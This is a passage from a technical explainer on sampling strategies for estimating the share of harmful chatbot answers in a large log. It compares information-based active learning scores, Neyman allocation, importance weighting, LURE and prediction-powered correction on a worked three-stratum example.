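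*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gave the name "active surveying" to choosing which items to label in order to predict the proportion that belong to a class. It distinguished this from "active search", which aims to find as many members of the class as possible.

The closest recent method is for testing AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, set $\psi$ equal to a model's average score on the whole benchmark and use the Gaussian form of the information gain:

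$$\text{EIG}_R(i) = -\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \frac{\text{Cov}(y_i, R)^2}{\text{Var}(R)\,\text{Var}(y_i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's score on question $i$. Since $\text{Var}(R)$ is the same for every question, this ranks the questions in the same order as the expected fall in variance.

The method derives the covariances from how earlier models did on each question. It groups questions with the same record and treats the new model's ability on each group as unknown. The more similar two groups' records are, the more strongly the method assumes that the model's abilities on them are correlated, so one score changes the predictions for many other questions. In the experiments, choosing questions actively worked better than choosing them at random when the earlier results distinguished the questions well.

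*ProEval* (2026) also picks benchmark questions by how much they reduce the variance of the average, and attributes part of its efficiency to getting accurate averages while individual scores remain uncertain. Its target is slightly different because, as Cordero Encinar and colleagues point out, it averages the model's underlying abilities rather than its actual scores. Its estimate can therefore miss the true average even when many questions have been scored. An auditor faces the same choice between estimating the share of harmful answers in this month's log and estimating the underlying rate that produced them. If pharmacists read the whole log, they would know the share exactly but would still be uncertain about the underlying rate.

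### The same approach with other targets

Engineers who place sensors call the general approach *goal-oriented* experimental design. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Jakeman, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting a contaminant's concentration at a downstream point in a channel. Sensors near the inflow give the most information about the model's parameters, but those parameters have little effect on the prediction. Sensors along the path to the downstream point are far better for predicting the concentration there. In the paper's test problem, the design that maximised information about the parameters did no better than random placement, to within statistical error.

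The calculation is hard if the prediction depends on the parameters in a complicated way. *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) simulates many possible results for each candidate experiment. For each result, it samples the parameters that remain plausible, computes the prediction from every sample, and measures how far the distribution of predictions has shifted. Chakraborty and colleagues do something similar for models that can generate data but cannot give the probability of a result. Auditors have an easier problem. $R$ is a single number, a plain average of labels, so the covariance formula is usually enough.

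In some fields nobody can ever observe the target. Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic (2025), in *Causal-EPIG*, want to know how much a treatment helps a given kind of patient. Each patient either had the treatment or did not, so a record shows one outcome and never the difference between two. Measuring even that one outcome may take a biopsy or years of follow-up, which is why the choice of patients matters. They try two targets:

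$$I\big(y; (y_*(0), y_*(1))\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I\big(y; \tau(x_*)\big)$$

The first is information about a target patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. The second is information about the average effect $\tau$ for patients like the target. Both did better than standard methods, but neither was always best. Targeting the effect directly needs fewer labels when the data contain enough signal to learn it, while modelling both outcomes uses some more labels but gives a more robust model.

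I think this result should make an auditor a little cautious about estimand-targeted sampling. It uses labels efficiently, but that advantage depends on a model that may be poor when there are few labels. The choice of target also matters if the auditor compares two versions of a chatbot. A label that raises the expected rate of harm equally for both versions doesn't help estimate the difference between them, even though it is informative about each rate.

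Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, developed a score for measuring a fixed model's average error. They train a *surrogate model*, which predicts what label each example would get, and estimate the error by averaging the loss the surrogate expects over the whole pool. In an audit the surrogate would predict the expert's verdict. Their score, XWED (expected weighted disagreement), is BALD with the loss $L$ as a weight:

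$$\text{XWED}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-L(y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid \theta}\big[-L(y)\log \pi(y \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the surrogate's prediction and $L(y)$ is the loss of the model under test if the true label is $y$. If $L$ were always 1, this would be BALD. With the real loss, disagreement inside the surrogate counts for more when it concerns labels that would add a lot to the measured error. BALD takes no account of that error at all.

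An auditor could replace the loss with severity, so that $L = s$ for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The split between 0.05 and 0.95 would then score 0.36 bits for a minor harm with weight 1 and 36 for a dangerous one with weight 100. This improves on BALD for estimating $R_{\text{sev}}$. But XWED depends only on the candidate, not on how many other outputs its label would inform, so it would still give the garbled text and the new-drug answer the same score if their severity were equal.

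### Should the target be the decision?

Two papers from 2026 argue that even the right quantity may be the wrong target, because people want information in order to act on it. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, start with a loss $\ell(\psi, a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the truth is $\psi$. They then choose the label that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i}\left[\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{\psi \mid y_i}\big[\ell(\psi, a)\big]\right]$$

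To value a review, the auditor finds the action with the lowest expected loss for each label the expert might give, then averages those losses over the possible labels. In an audit, the action might be publishing a number. Squared error gives expected variance reduction, and log loss gives expected information gain. Other losses give other rules, and for a broad class of them Huang and colleagues solve the minimisation over actions exactly, which makes the method practical.

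They tested what happens when a rule for choosing measurements minimises a different error from the one used to judge the result. The task was to learn a curve from 3 initial measurements and 25 chosen ones. One rule minimised ordinary squared error, and the other minimised a weighted error in which mistakes counted much more where the curve was high. Over 25 runs, the average squared error was 0.34 for the ordinary rule, 0.92 for random choice and 1.59 for the weighted rule. The weighted rule had the lowest weighted error, at 72, compared with 107 for the ordinary rule and 343 for random choice. So choosing measurements to minimise the wrong error can give worse results than choosing them at random. Similarly, reviews chosen to estimate $R_{\text{sev}}$ may give a poor estimate of $R$.

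In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) choose the experiment that minimizes the expected loss from a later decision, such as the dose of a drug. They prove that when only certain linear combinations of the parameters affect the decision, reducing uncertainty about anything else does not affect the choice of experiment. They also found that many more experiments led to nearly equally good decisions than the information gain would suggest.

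This argument seems right to me when the auditor knows the decision in advance, but often they don't. An engineer may use a published rate of harm to decide whether to retrain the model, a hospital to decide whether to allow it, and a regulator to decide whether to investigate, and the same error in the rate would have different consequences for each. Squared error in $R$ is a reasonable compromise for a number with many uses.

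But it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and understating harm is probably worse. Jakeman and colleagues criticise earlier goal-oriented methods because they value all reductions in uncertainty equally and cannot prioritise rare outcomes with serious consequences. Their alternative lets the user put more weight on the bad tail of the prediction and on unlucky datasets. Huang and colleagues tested an asymmetric loss function on house-price data that penalised large overestimates most. Each rule performed best on the loss function it was built for, often by a factor of about ten.

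### What the auditor has to supply

Estimand-targeted sampling needs a joint model of the labels, because a list of risk scores does not provide the covariances between them. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead gives each test prompt an independent prior and updates it by sampling several responses to that prompt. This works when the tester can try the same prompt again. But with independent priors over logged outputs, every $\text{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$ with $j \ne i$ would be zero, and a thousand reviews would provide no information about the other 999,000 answers.

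The auditor also needs a target distribution. For $R$, this is the pool, with every output counted once. For a claim about next month, it would have to be a forecast of next month's questions.

A fixed ranking is unsuitable because the value of each review changes as labels come in. All 10,000 new-drug answers start with the same value, and they would fill the top thousand places in such a ranking. After the first label, a second is worth about a tenth as much. If the first two labels agree, a third is worth $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$, less than a label on a wine answer, so the next reviews should go elsewhere. Pharmacists will want to review answers in batches. In a Gaussian model with fixed settings, the auditor can plan a whole batch in advance because the fall in variance does not depend on what the labels are. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tried selecting in batches and looking further ahead,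 and got results similar to those from choosing one question at a time.

The hardest requirement is calibrated uncertainty. In the example, the copies allow only two possibilities for the new drug, that about 5% of its answers are harmful or that about 95% are. If the true rate is 60%, there is a 36% chance that the first two answers reviewed are both harmful, and the model will then estimate the rate at about 95% for all 10,000 answers. That is an error of 0.35 percentage points in $R$, not far below the standard error of a thousand random reviews. The formula would also send no more of these answers for review for a while, so the error could persist. A better model would allow for rates in between and would need more than two labels to estimate the rate.

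A model can also be wrong about which outputs resemble each other. In a Gaussian process, a few settings determine how quickly the correlation between two outputs fades as they become less similar. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG ignores what a label would reveal about these settings, and the covariance formula ignores it too if the auditor treats the settings as known. Cordero Encinar and colleagues re-estimate the settings at intervals as scores arrive. When too many questions share the same record, they also switch from active selection to random draws, because the model under test may behave differently on questions that the method cannot tell apart.

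## How would each rule divide the same 1,000 reviews?

The following example is invented, but it resembles many real logs in that nearly every output looks safe to the classifier. A *stratum* is a group of outputs with similar risk scores. Suppose the million chatbot answers fall into three strata:

| Stratum | Answers | Share of pool | True harm rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
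| Low score | 990,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 |
| Middle score | 9,000 | 0.9% | 50% | 4,500 |
| High score | 1,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 950 |

There are 6,440 harmful answers, so $R = 0.644\%$. The auditor knows the sizes of the strata but not the harm rates. We assume each rule sets only how many answers to take from each stratum, and the auditor then draws that many from it at random.

### What one more review is worth

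Let $q$ be the unknown harm rate in one stratum. A *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about such a rate, because it works like a tally of earlier reviews. The auditor starts with $a$ imagined harmful verdicts and $b$ imagined harmless ones, and each real verdict adds one to the matching count. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, track a classifier's accuracy in each group of inputs this way. With $s = a + b$ prior reviews (here $s$ is a count, not a severity weight), the mean and variance of $q$ are

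$$m = \frac{a}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{s+1}$$

The value of a review is the expected fall in the variance of $R$, which is $\text{Cov}(y,R)^2/\text{Var}(y)$. A stratum with share $W$ of the pool contributes $Wq$ to $R$. If labels in one stratum give no information about the others, then $\text{Cov}(y,R) = Wv$. The label's own variance is $m(1-m)$, which equals $v(s+1)$. So one more review reduces the variance of $R$ by

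$$\frac{(Wv)^2}{v(s+1)} = \frac{W^2 v}{s+1}$$

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, use the same approach to choose test tasks for software agents, with a Beta distribution for each group of similar tasks. Their formula keeps the direct contribution of each task's own result, which matters in a benchmark of 300 tasks.

Suppose the auditor has no prior information and starts every stratum with one imagined verdict of each kind. Then $v/(s+1)$ is $1/36$ in every stratum, so the value of a first review depends only on the stratum's size. The low stratum is 110 times as large as the middle one, so its first review is worth $110^2 = 12{,}100$ times as much. If the pharmacists find no harmful answers in the low stratum, the first 73 reviews all go there and the 74th goes to the middle one.

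### Neyman allocation

Substituting for $v$ turns the value of a review into $W^2 m(1-m)/(s+1)^2$. Each new label adds one to $s$, so the value falls as reviews accumulate in a stratum, and another stratum eventually offers more. If the auditor always takes the most valuable review, the values in the three strata stay roughly level. In the long run $m$ approaches the true rate $p$ and the imagined reviews stop mattering, so the values are level when each stratum's count is proportional to $W\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a budget of $n$ reviews, stratum $h$ receives

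$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_g W_g\sigma_g}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

This is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for planning surveys. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that choosing reviews one at a time can give the estimate its lowest possible variance when the standard deviations are known. A stratum with $n_h$ reviews adds $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h$ to the variance, and one more review reduces this by $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$. These reductions only get smaller within a stratum, so taking the largest one available at each step minimizes the total variance for any budget.

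Statisticians developed much the same approach decades ago. Mendelson and Elliott (2026), in *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity*, describe work from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, some of it on proportions, that divided a sample between strata to minimise the expected variance after the survey. They found little work on such designs since 1990.

### What BALD and EPIG do in the long run

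The same Beta distributions give approximate scores for the other two rules. For a small spread of rates, BALD is about half the variance of $q$ times the curvature of the entropy function, which is $1/[m(1-m)]$ in size. For EPIG, the expected information about a random target's label, two labels in the same stratum have a correlation of $1/(s+1)$, and their mutual information is about half the square of that. The target falls in the stratum with probability $W$. With natural logarithms,

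$$\text{BALD} \approx \frac{1}{2(s+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{EPIG} \approx \frac{W}{2(s+1)^2}$$

A stratum's BALD score depends only on its number of reviews, so the scores are equal when every stratum gets the same number, whatever its size. EPIG scores are equal when the review counts are proportional to $\sqrt{W}$. Neither score depends on the harm rate.

Large-sample theory supports the result for BALD. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves that under certain smoothness conditions, always choosing the label with the most information about the parameters eventually minimises the determinant of their covariance matrix. With separate strata, the determinant is the product of the variances $p_h(1-p_h)/n_h$. The harm rates $p_h$ only multiply this product by a constant, so for a fixed total number of reviews,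 it is smallest when every stratum gets the same number. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives the same balanced allocation for experiments with yes-or-no responses.

Both approximations overstate the scores when the harm rate is very low. If the tally for a stratum contains the equivalent of one harmful answer among thousands, the exact BALD score is about 15% below the formula and the exact EPIG score about 23% below. With the equivalent of a tenth of a harmful answer, the exact scores are 62% and 67% below. Both rules would then send the low stratum somewhat fewer reviews than the formulas suggest. Kujala's proof doesn't cover this extreme, because it requires the logarithm of a label's probability to change smoothly with the rate, and that condition fails as the rate approaches zero.

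### The results

To estimate $R$ from uneven counts, the auditor multiplies the share found harmful in each stratum by that stratum's share of the pool and adds the results, which is a simple form of importance weighting. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give an exact version in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that replaces $1/n_h$ with $1/n_h - 1/N_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of outputs in the stratum. The correction hardly matters here. The table uses the long-run split for each rule.

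| Rule | Low | Middle | High | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random | about 990 | about 9 | about 1 | 0.253 |
| Proportional strata | 990 | 9 | 1 | 0.181 |
| BALD | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.173 |
| EPIG | 887 | 85 | 28 | 0.116 |
| Neyman | 869 | 125 | 6 | 0.114 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | no estimate for the whole pool |

A simple random sample would need about 4,900 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 1,000. Part of that gain comes from stratification alone. In a simple random sample, the number of middle-score answers varies by chance, which moves the estimate a lot because half of them are harmful. Proportional sampling removes this variation by fixing the number at nine.

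BALD does slightly better than proportional sampling, but only because proportional sampling gives the middle stratum nine reviews, which is far too few. BALD puts a third of the reviews in the high stratum, which holds one answer in a thousand, even though 98% of the remaining variance comes from the low stratum.

EPIG almost matches the best split, partly by luck. If the rate in the low stratum were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, Neyman allocation would send 677 reviews to the low stratum, 308 to the middle and 15 to the high, for a standard error of 0.046 points. EPIG's long-run split would stay the same and give a standard error of 0.059 points, so it would need about 64% more reviews to match Neyman allocation.

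Estimating every stratum's rate accurately is a different goal from estimating $R$ accurately. Ji and colleagues minimise the sum of the variances of the stratum rates, weighting each variance by the stratum's share rather than by the share squared. The best counts are then proportional to $\sqrt{W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)}$. In the example, this gives 367, 553 and 80 reviews, and the standard error of $R$ is 0.164 points.

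### Reviewing only the middle

Uncertainty sampling sends all 1,000 reviews to the middle stratum, because it contains 9,000 answers with scores near 0.5. The pharmacists measure the rate there precisely but learn nothing about the 990 harmful answers that the classifier scored as safe.

To report a figure for the whole pool, the auditor has to assume something about the other strata. Suppose they treat the low stratum as harmless and accept the classifier's figure of 95% for the high one. On average they will report 0.545%, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points based on the middle stratum alone. That average is 0.099 points too low, about seven times the reported standard error.

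This estimate has a typical error of 0.100 points, slightly less than the 0.114 from Neyman allocation. The rate in the low stratum happens to be close to the assumed zero, so the bias adds less error than the noise from estimating a rare event would. But the auditor cannot tell from these reviews that the bias is small. If 1% of low-score answers were harmful, there would be 9,900 of them, and the auditor would still publish 0.545% with the same standard error. With Neyman allocation, the pharmacists would find about nine harmful answers in the low stratum, and the estimate would rise. More reviews also reduce the error under Neyman allocation, which becomes the more accurate method at about 1,300 reviews, but they don't remove the bias from uncertainty sampling.

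### More severe harms among the low scores

Harmful answers in the low stratum might be ten times as severe as the others, for example if the classifier catches rude or obviously reckless answers but misses plausible ones with a wrong dose. An auditor who wants the severity-weighted rate would then multiply the low stratum's $W\sigma$ by ten, and the Neyman allocation would change to 985, 14 and 1 reviews.

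BALD and EPIG would divide the reviews as before, because neither formula includes severity. An auditor who reviewed only the middle stratum would miss 64% of the harm when it is weighted by severity, compared with 15% when all harmful answers count equally.

The new split is worse for estimating the unweighted rate. It puts only 14 reviews in the middle stratum, which raises the standard error of $R$ from 0.114 to 0.158 points. An auditor who plans to publish both figures would need a compromise between the two splits.

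### A strong prior that low scores are safe

Suppose an earlier audit reviewed 5,000 answers from the low stratum and found five harmful, and the auditor believes nothing has changed since. The auditor enters these as prior reviews, so $s = 5{,}000$ and $m = 0.1\%$, and starts each of the other two strata with one imagined harmful verdict and one imagined harmless verdict.

The first reviews now go to the middle stratum, and the low stratum gets none until roughly 750 have gone to the middle and high strata, nearly all of them to the middle. The final split is about 219, 748 and 33. If the prior is right, the standard deviation of the auditor's uncertainty about $R$ falls to 0.046 points, less than half the lowest value possible with 1,000 reviews and no earlier audit.

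A wrong prior produces a bad estimate. Suppose a software update has raised the true rate in the low stratum to 1%. The pharmacists find more harmful answers than expected, so the auditor sends more reviews there, about 370 in all. But three or four harmful answers among 370 barely change an estimate that also includes 5,000 earlier reviews, so the auditor estimates the rate at about 0.16%. The error in $R$ is about 0.8 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainty. Old reviews should therefore count for less than new ones if the model or its users may have changed, though we can't tell from this example how much less.

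Trusting the classifier's scores can have the same effect as trusting an old audit. Liu and colleagues studied question-answering systems that cite evidence, using human labels for whether the evidence supports each answer. In one system, the answers in the top group scored almost 1, so an allocation based on the scores cut that group from 25 reviews to 5. But people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. The mean squared error was 72% higher than with proportional sampling.

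### Estimating the standard deviations

Without an earlier audit, reviewers can estimate the standard deviations for Neyman's formula from a pilot sample in each stratum, but the formula can divide the remaining budget badly if the pilot is small. Ten random answers from the low stratum will include no harmful ones 99% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no more reviews to that stratum, and the standard error is 0.99 points, almost four times that of a simple random sample.

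*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) prevents this by adding half a correct output and half an incorrect one to each pilot. With no harmful answers among the ten in the low stratum's pilot, the estimated rate there becomes 4.5%, which is far too high but much safer than an estimate of zero. The low stratum then gets about 960 reviews and the middle about 30, and the standard error is 0.130 points.

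Morikawa and colleagues randomize the allocation instead. Before each review, their method draws a plausible variance for every stratum, using a wider range where there are few labels. In a test on five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%, its mean squared error was at most 14% above that of Neyman allocation with known variances. A rule that treated the estimated variances as correct and always took the review that looked best had a mean squared error up to 79 times as large. They also recommend a minimum number of reviews per stratum, because small groups may matter for safety even if they barely affect the average.

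An auditor can also combine a pilot with prior beliefs. In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues estimated what share of 45,820 files from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, were real documents rather than title pages or indexes. A short script sorted the files into 42,376 that looked real and 3,444 that did not. A pilot of ten files from each group showed no sorting errors, but the researchers had seen errors while exploring the data, so they included that knowledge as a prior. A Bayesian version of Neyman allocation then assigned 185 of 200 reviews to the first group and 15 to the second. The full sample showed no errors either, so the estimate of how many files the script had missorted depended heavily on the prior. The uncertainty range for the number of real documents still narrowed from more than 3,100 to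 fewer than 1,000.

### When the rules agree

Uncertainty sampling and estimand-targeted sampling choose similar outputs when the strata are about equal in size. If each of the three strata held a third of the pool, with the same harm rates as before, Neyman allocation would assign 667 reviews to the middle stratum, 291 to the high and 42 to the low. An auditor might have such a pool when studying only answers that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious.

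The two rules agree exactly when the auditor is certain that every risk score is the true probability of harm and that the labels are independent. Reviewing an answer then reveals only that answer's label, which reduces the variance of $R$ by $p_i(1-p_i)/N^2$. This reduction is largest for a score of 0.5, so both rules rank the answers in the same order. But the auditor has little left to learn in that case. The standard deviation of their estimate of the number of harmful answers in the pool would be 57 before any reviews and 55 after a thousand.

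## How can a fair estimate be made from an unevenly chosen sample?

An auditor who samples from strata already corrects for uneven selection, because each stratum's result counts in proportion to the stratum's size. The same correction works for single outputs, without any strata, if the auditor knows how likely each one was to be selected. *Importance weighting* divides each reviewed result by its sampling probability. If answer $i$ has probability $q_i$ of selection on each draw, the estimate from $n$ draws is

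$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_{i_k}}{N q_{i_k}}$$

where $i_k$ is the answer selected on draw $k$. With uniform sampling, $q_i = 1/N$, every weight is 1, and $\hat{R}$ is the plain share of reviewed answers that are harmful. An answer with ten times that probability turns up ten times as often and counts a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_i}{N q_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\frac{y_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = R$$

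Inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias it. The calculation uses the selection probabilities, which the auditor sets and therefore knows exactly, even if the scores behind them are badly wrong.

Survey statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It strictly applies to sampling with replacement, but it is a standard approximation when each item has only a small chance of selection (*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, 2026). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples online content daily, favouring items with high risk scores and many views, and then divides by the sampling probability. The risk score affects which items go to review but is never used as a label.

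### The LURE estimator

Pharmacists will not read the same answer twice, and the auditor may want to revise the probabilities after each label. Ordinary importance weights are then biased, because an answer that has been reviewed cannot come up again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solved this with *LURE*, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which Kossen and colleagues then used to test models. For $M$ reviews in total, the estimate and the weight on review $m$ are

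$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q(i_m)} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $q(i_m)$ is the selected answer's chance of being drawn at step $m$, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the chance it would have had if the auditor had drawn uniformly from the unreviewed answers.

Suppose the pool holds three answers, A, B and C, and only A is harmful, so $R = 1/3$. The auditor can review only two. The classifier rates A as riskier than the others, so the first draw picks A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. The second draw is from the two remaining answers, with their probabilities in the same ratio as before.

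| Order of review | Probability | Weight on A | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A first, then B or C | 1/2 | 0.833 | 0.417 |
| B or C first, then A | 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| B and C only | 1/6 | – | 0 |

The average estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.417) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.375) = 0.333$, which is exactly right. The unweighted share of harmful answers would average 0.417, and an estimate using ordinary importance weights would average 0.25. LURE also has a smaller standard error here than picking two answers uniformly at random (0.15 instead of 0.24).

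Farquhar and colleagues first built a simpler unbiased estimator, but it gives early reviews more weight than late ones even when sampling is uniform. LURE removes this imbalance. Its weights average 1 at every step, and all equal 1 under uniform sampling. In a pool of a million with a thousand reviews, the fraction $(N-M)/(N-m)$ is never below 0.999, so $v_m$ is almost the same as the ordinary weight $1/(Nq)$, which the calculations below use.

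### Why every output needs a chance

Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the auditor gives some set of outputs a probability of zero, the average estimate falls short of $R$ by exactly the harm in that set, divided by $N$. In the three-stratum example, leaving out the low-score answers produces the shortfall of 0.099 points.

Always reviewing the single most informative output has the same defect in an extreme form, because at each step every other output has zero probability of being selected. The LURE formula will still produce a number, but the selected output has $q = 1$, so the weights fall from 0.001 on the first review to 0.000001 on the last. If pharmacists marked half of the thousand answers harmful, spread evenly over the sequence, the formula would return about 0.025%.

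Farquhar and colleagues suggest, as one repair, drawing uniformly with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise taking the top-ranked output. This removes the bias but can waste many reviews. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a harmful answer that turns up in a uniform draw counts ten times, and the standard error in the three-stratum example is about 0.8 points. The auditor could have achieved the same precision with 100 random reviews.

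It is usually better to draw every output at random in proportion to some score $a_i$, and to mix in a uniform share:

$$q_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$, however small the score. The size of the uniform share is a matter of judgement. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses one half by default when the predictor is still learning from the labels. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) sets the share according to the quality of the scores, so that the result is never worse than uniform sampling. Whatever the mixture, the auditor has to record each probability at the time of the draw, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after the classifier changes.

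### Drawing by the square root of the risk

The information scores discussed earlier are poor choices for $a_i$. They measure how much a label would inform a model's predictions for other outputs, whereas importance weighting uses each label only as evidence about its own output. In the example of the new drug and the garbled text, an auditor who drew answers in proportion to the expected fall in $\text{Var}(R)$ would be about a million times less likely to select a given garbled answer than a given new-drug answer. If the garbled answer were selected and found harmful, it would count about a million times as much as a harmful new-drug answer. Kossen and colleagues found in 2022 that LURE estimates became very noisy when they sampled by BALD or by their own score, XWED.

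The right score comes from the variance of the weighted estimate, which for yes/no labels is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{y_i^2}{N^2 q_i} - R^2\right)$$

If the auditor knew all the labels, sampling in proportion to $y_i$ would be perfect. Every draw would be a harmful answer with a weight of exactly $R$, so one review would give the right rate. One option is to replace the unknown label with its expected value, the risk score $p_i$. In 2021 Kossen and colleagues recommended sampling by expected loss as the best possible method without knowing the labels.

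For yes/no harm labels this gains nothing. Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that a share $p$ of the answers with score $p$ are harmful. The scores then add up to $NR$, so sampling in proportion to them gives $q_i = p_i/(NR)$. Replacing $y_i^2$ with its expected value, which is also $p_i$, we get

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{N^2}\cdot\frac{NR}{p_i} - R^2\right) = \frac{R(1-R)}{n}$$

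This is the variance of a simple random sample. In the three-stratum example, both methods have a standard error of 0.253 points, but for different reasons. A random sample has too few reviews in the middle stratum. Sampling in proportion to $p$ sends only about 154 reviews to the low stratum, where each harmful answer found would add 0.64 points to the estimate. Most such audits would find no harmful answers there, and finding one would roughly double the estimate.

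To do better, the auditor needs to minimise $\sum_i p_i/q_i$ while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another makes no difference, so $p_i/q_i^2$ is the same for every output. Therefore

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{p_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{p_i}\right)^2 - R^2\right]$$

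With calibrated scores, this rule is never worse than simple random sampling, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The two methods are equally good only if every output has the same score. In the example, the rule allocates about 810 reviews to the low stratum, 165 to the middle and 25 to the high, and the standard error falls to 0.120 points.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, derive the general version. The variance depends on the square of the loss, so the auditor should take the expected value of the square and only then the root:

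$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L_i^2]}$$

For a label of 0 or 1, the square of the label is the label itself, so the formula reduces to $\sqrt{p_i}$. If a harmful answer would have a known severity $s_i$, the formula becomes $s_i\sqrt{p_i}$. An answer with a 0.1% chance of a harm of severity 100 should then be over four times as likely to be drawn as an answer with a 50% chance of a harm of severity 1. For the view-weighted rate, the score is $v_i\sqrt{p_i}$.

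The expected loss and its root mean square are close when the outcome is easy to predict. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) estimates totals by having an AI model predict a measurement for each unit and having people label a sample drawn according to those predictions. If the task is counting birds in images and the model's counts are nearly right, sampling by the predicted count is close to optimal. The gap is much larger for a harm label on an answer with a score of 0.001, where the expected value is 0.001 but the root mean square is 0.032.

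All of this relies on calibrated scores, but according to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), many neural networks are poorly calibrated, particularly for rare categories. The square-root rule gives some protection against this. Suppose the classifier scores the low stratum at 0.01% when the true rate is 0.1%. The standard error rises only from 0.120 to 0.134 points under the square-root rule, but from 0.253 to 0.741 when sampling in proportion to $p$.

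### Using the predictions as a correction

So far the scores have affected only which answers the pharmacists read. They also contain information about the answers nobody reads, and an auditor can use it without trusting the classifier. Let $f_i$ be the classifier's prediction for answer $i$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_{i_k} - f_{i_k}}{N q_{i_k}}$$

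The first term is the average prediction over the whole pool, which requires no reviews. The second term estimates the error in that average. If the average prediction is 0.60% and the auditor estimates from the weighted reviews that predictions are 0.05 percentage points too low on average, the auditor reports 0.65%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed set of predictions because the second term corrects the first term's error on average.

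Statisticians call the prediction a *control variate*, a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the one whose average is being estimated. With uniform sampling, the method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Zrnic and Candès extended it to uneven sampling. Under uniform sampling, the best linear correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and labels. In the three-stratum example, $\rho$ is 0.70, so the correction removes almost half of the variance and reduces the standard error from 0.253 to 0.181 points.

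Proportional strata give the same figure because sorting answers by score and correcting by score use the same information. Liu and colleagues found that after they sorted outputs into ten score groups, a correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

Because a bad prediction can make the estimate worse, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor $\lambda$. If predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, the full correction ($\lambda = 1$) helps only when their correlation is above one half, and half the correction ($\lambda = 1/2$) helps when it is above one quarter. The auditor can also estimate $\lambda$ from the labels, which introduces a small bias that shrinks toward zero as more outputs are reviewed.

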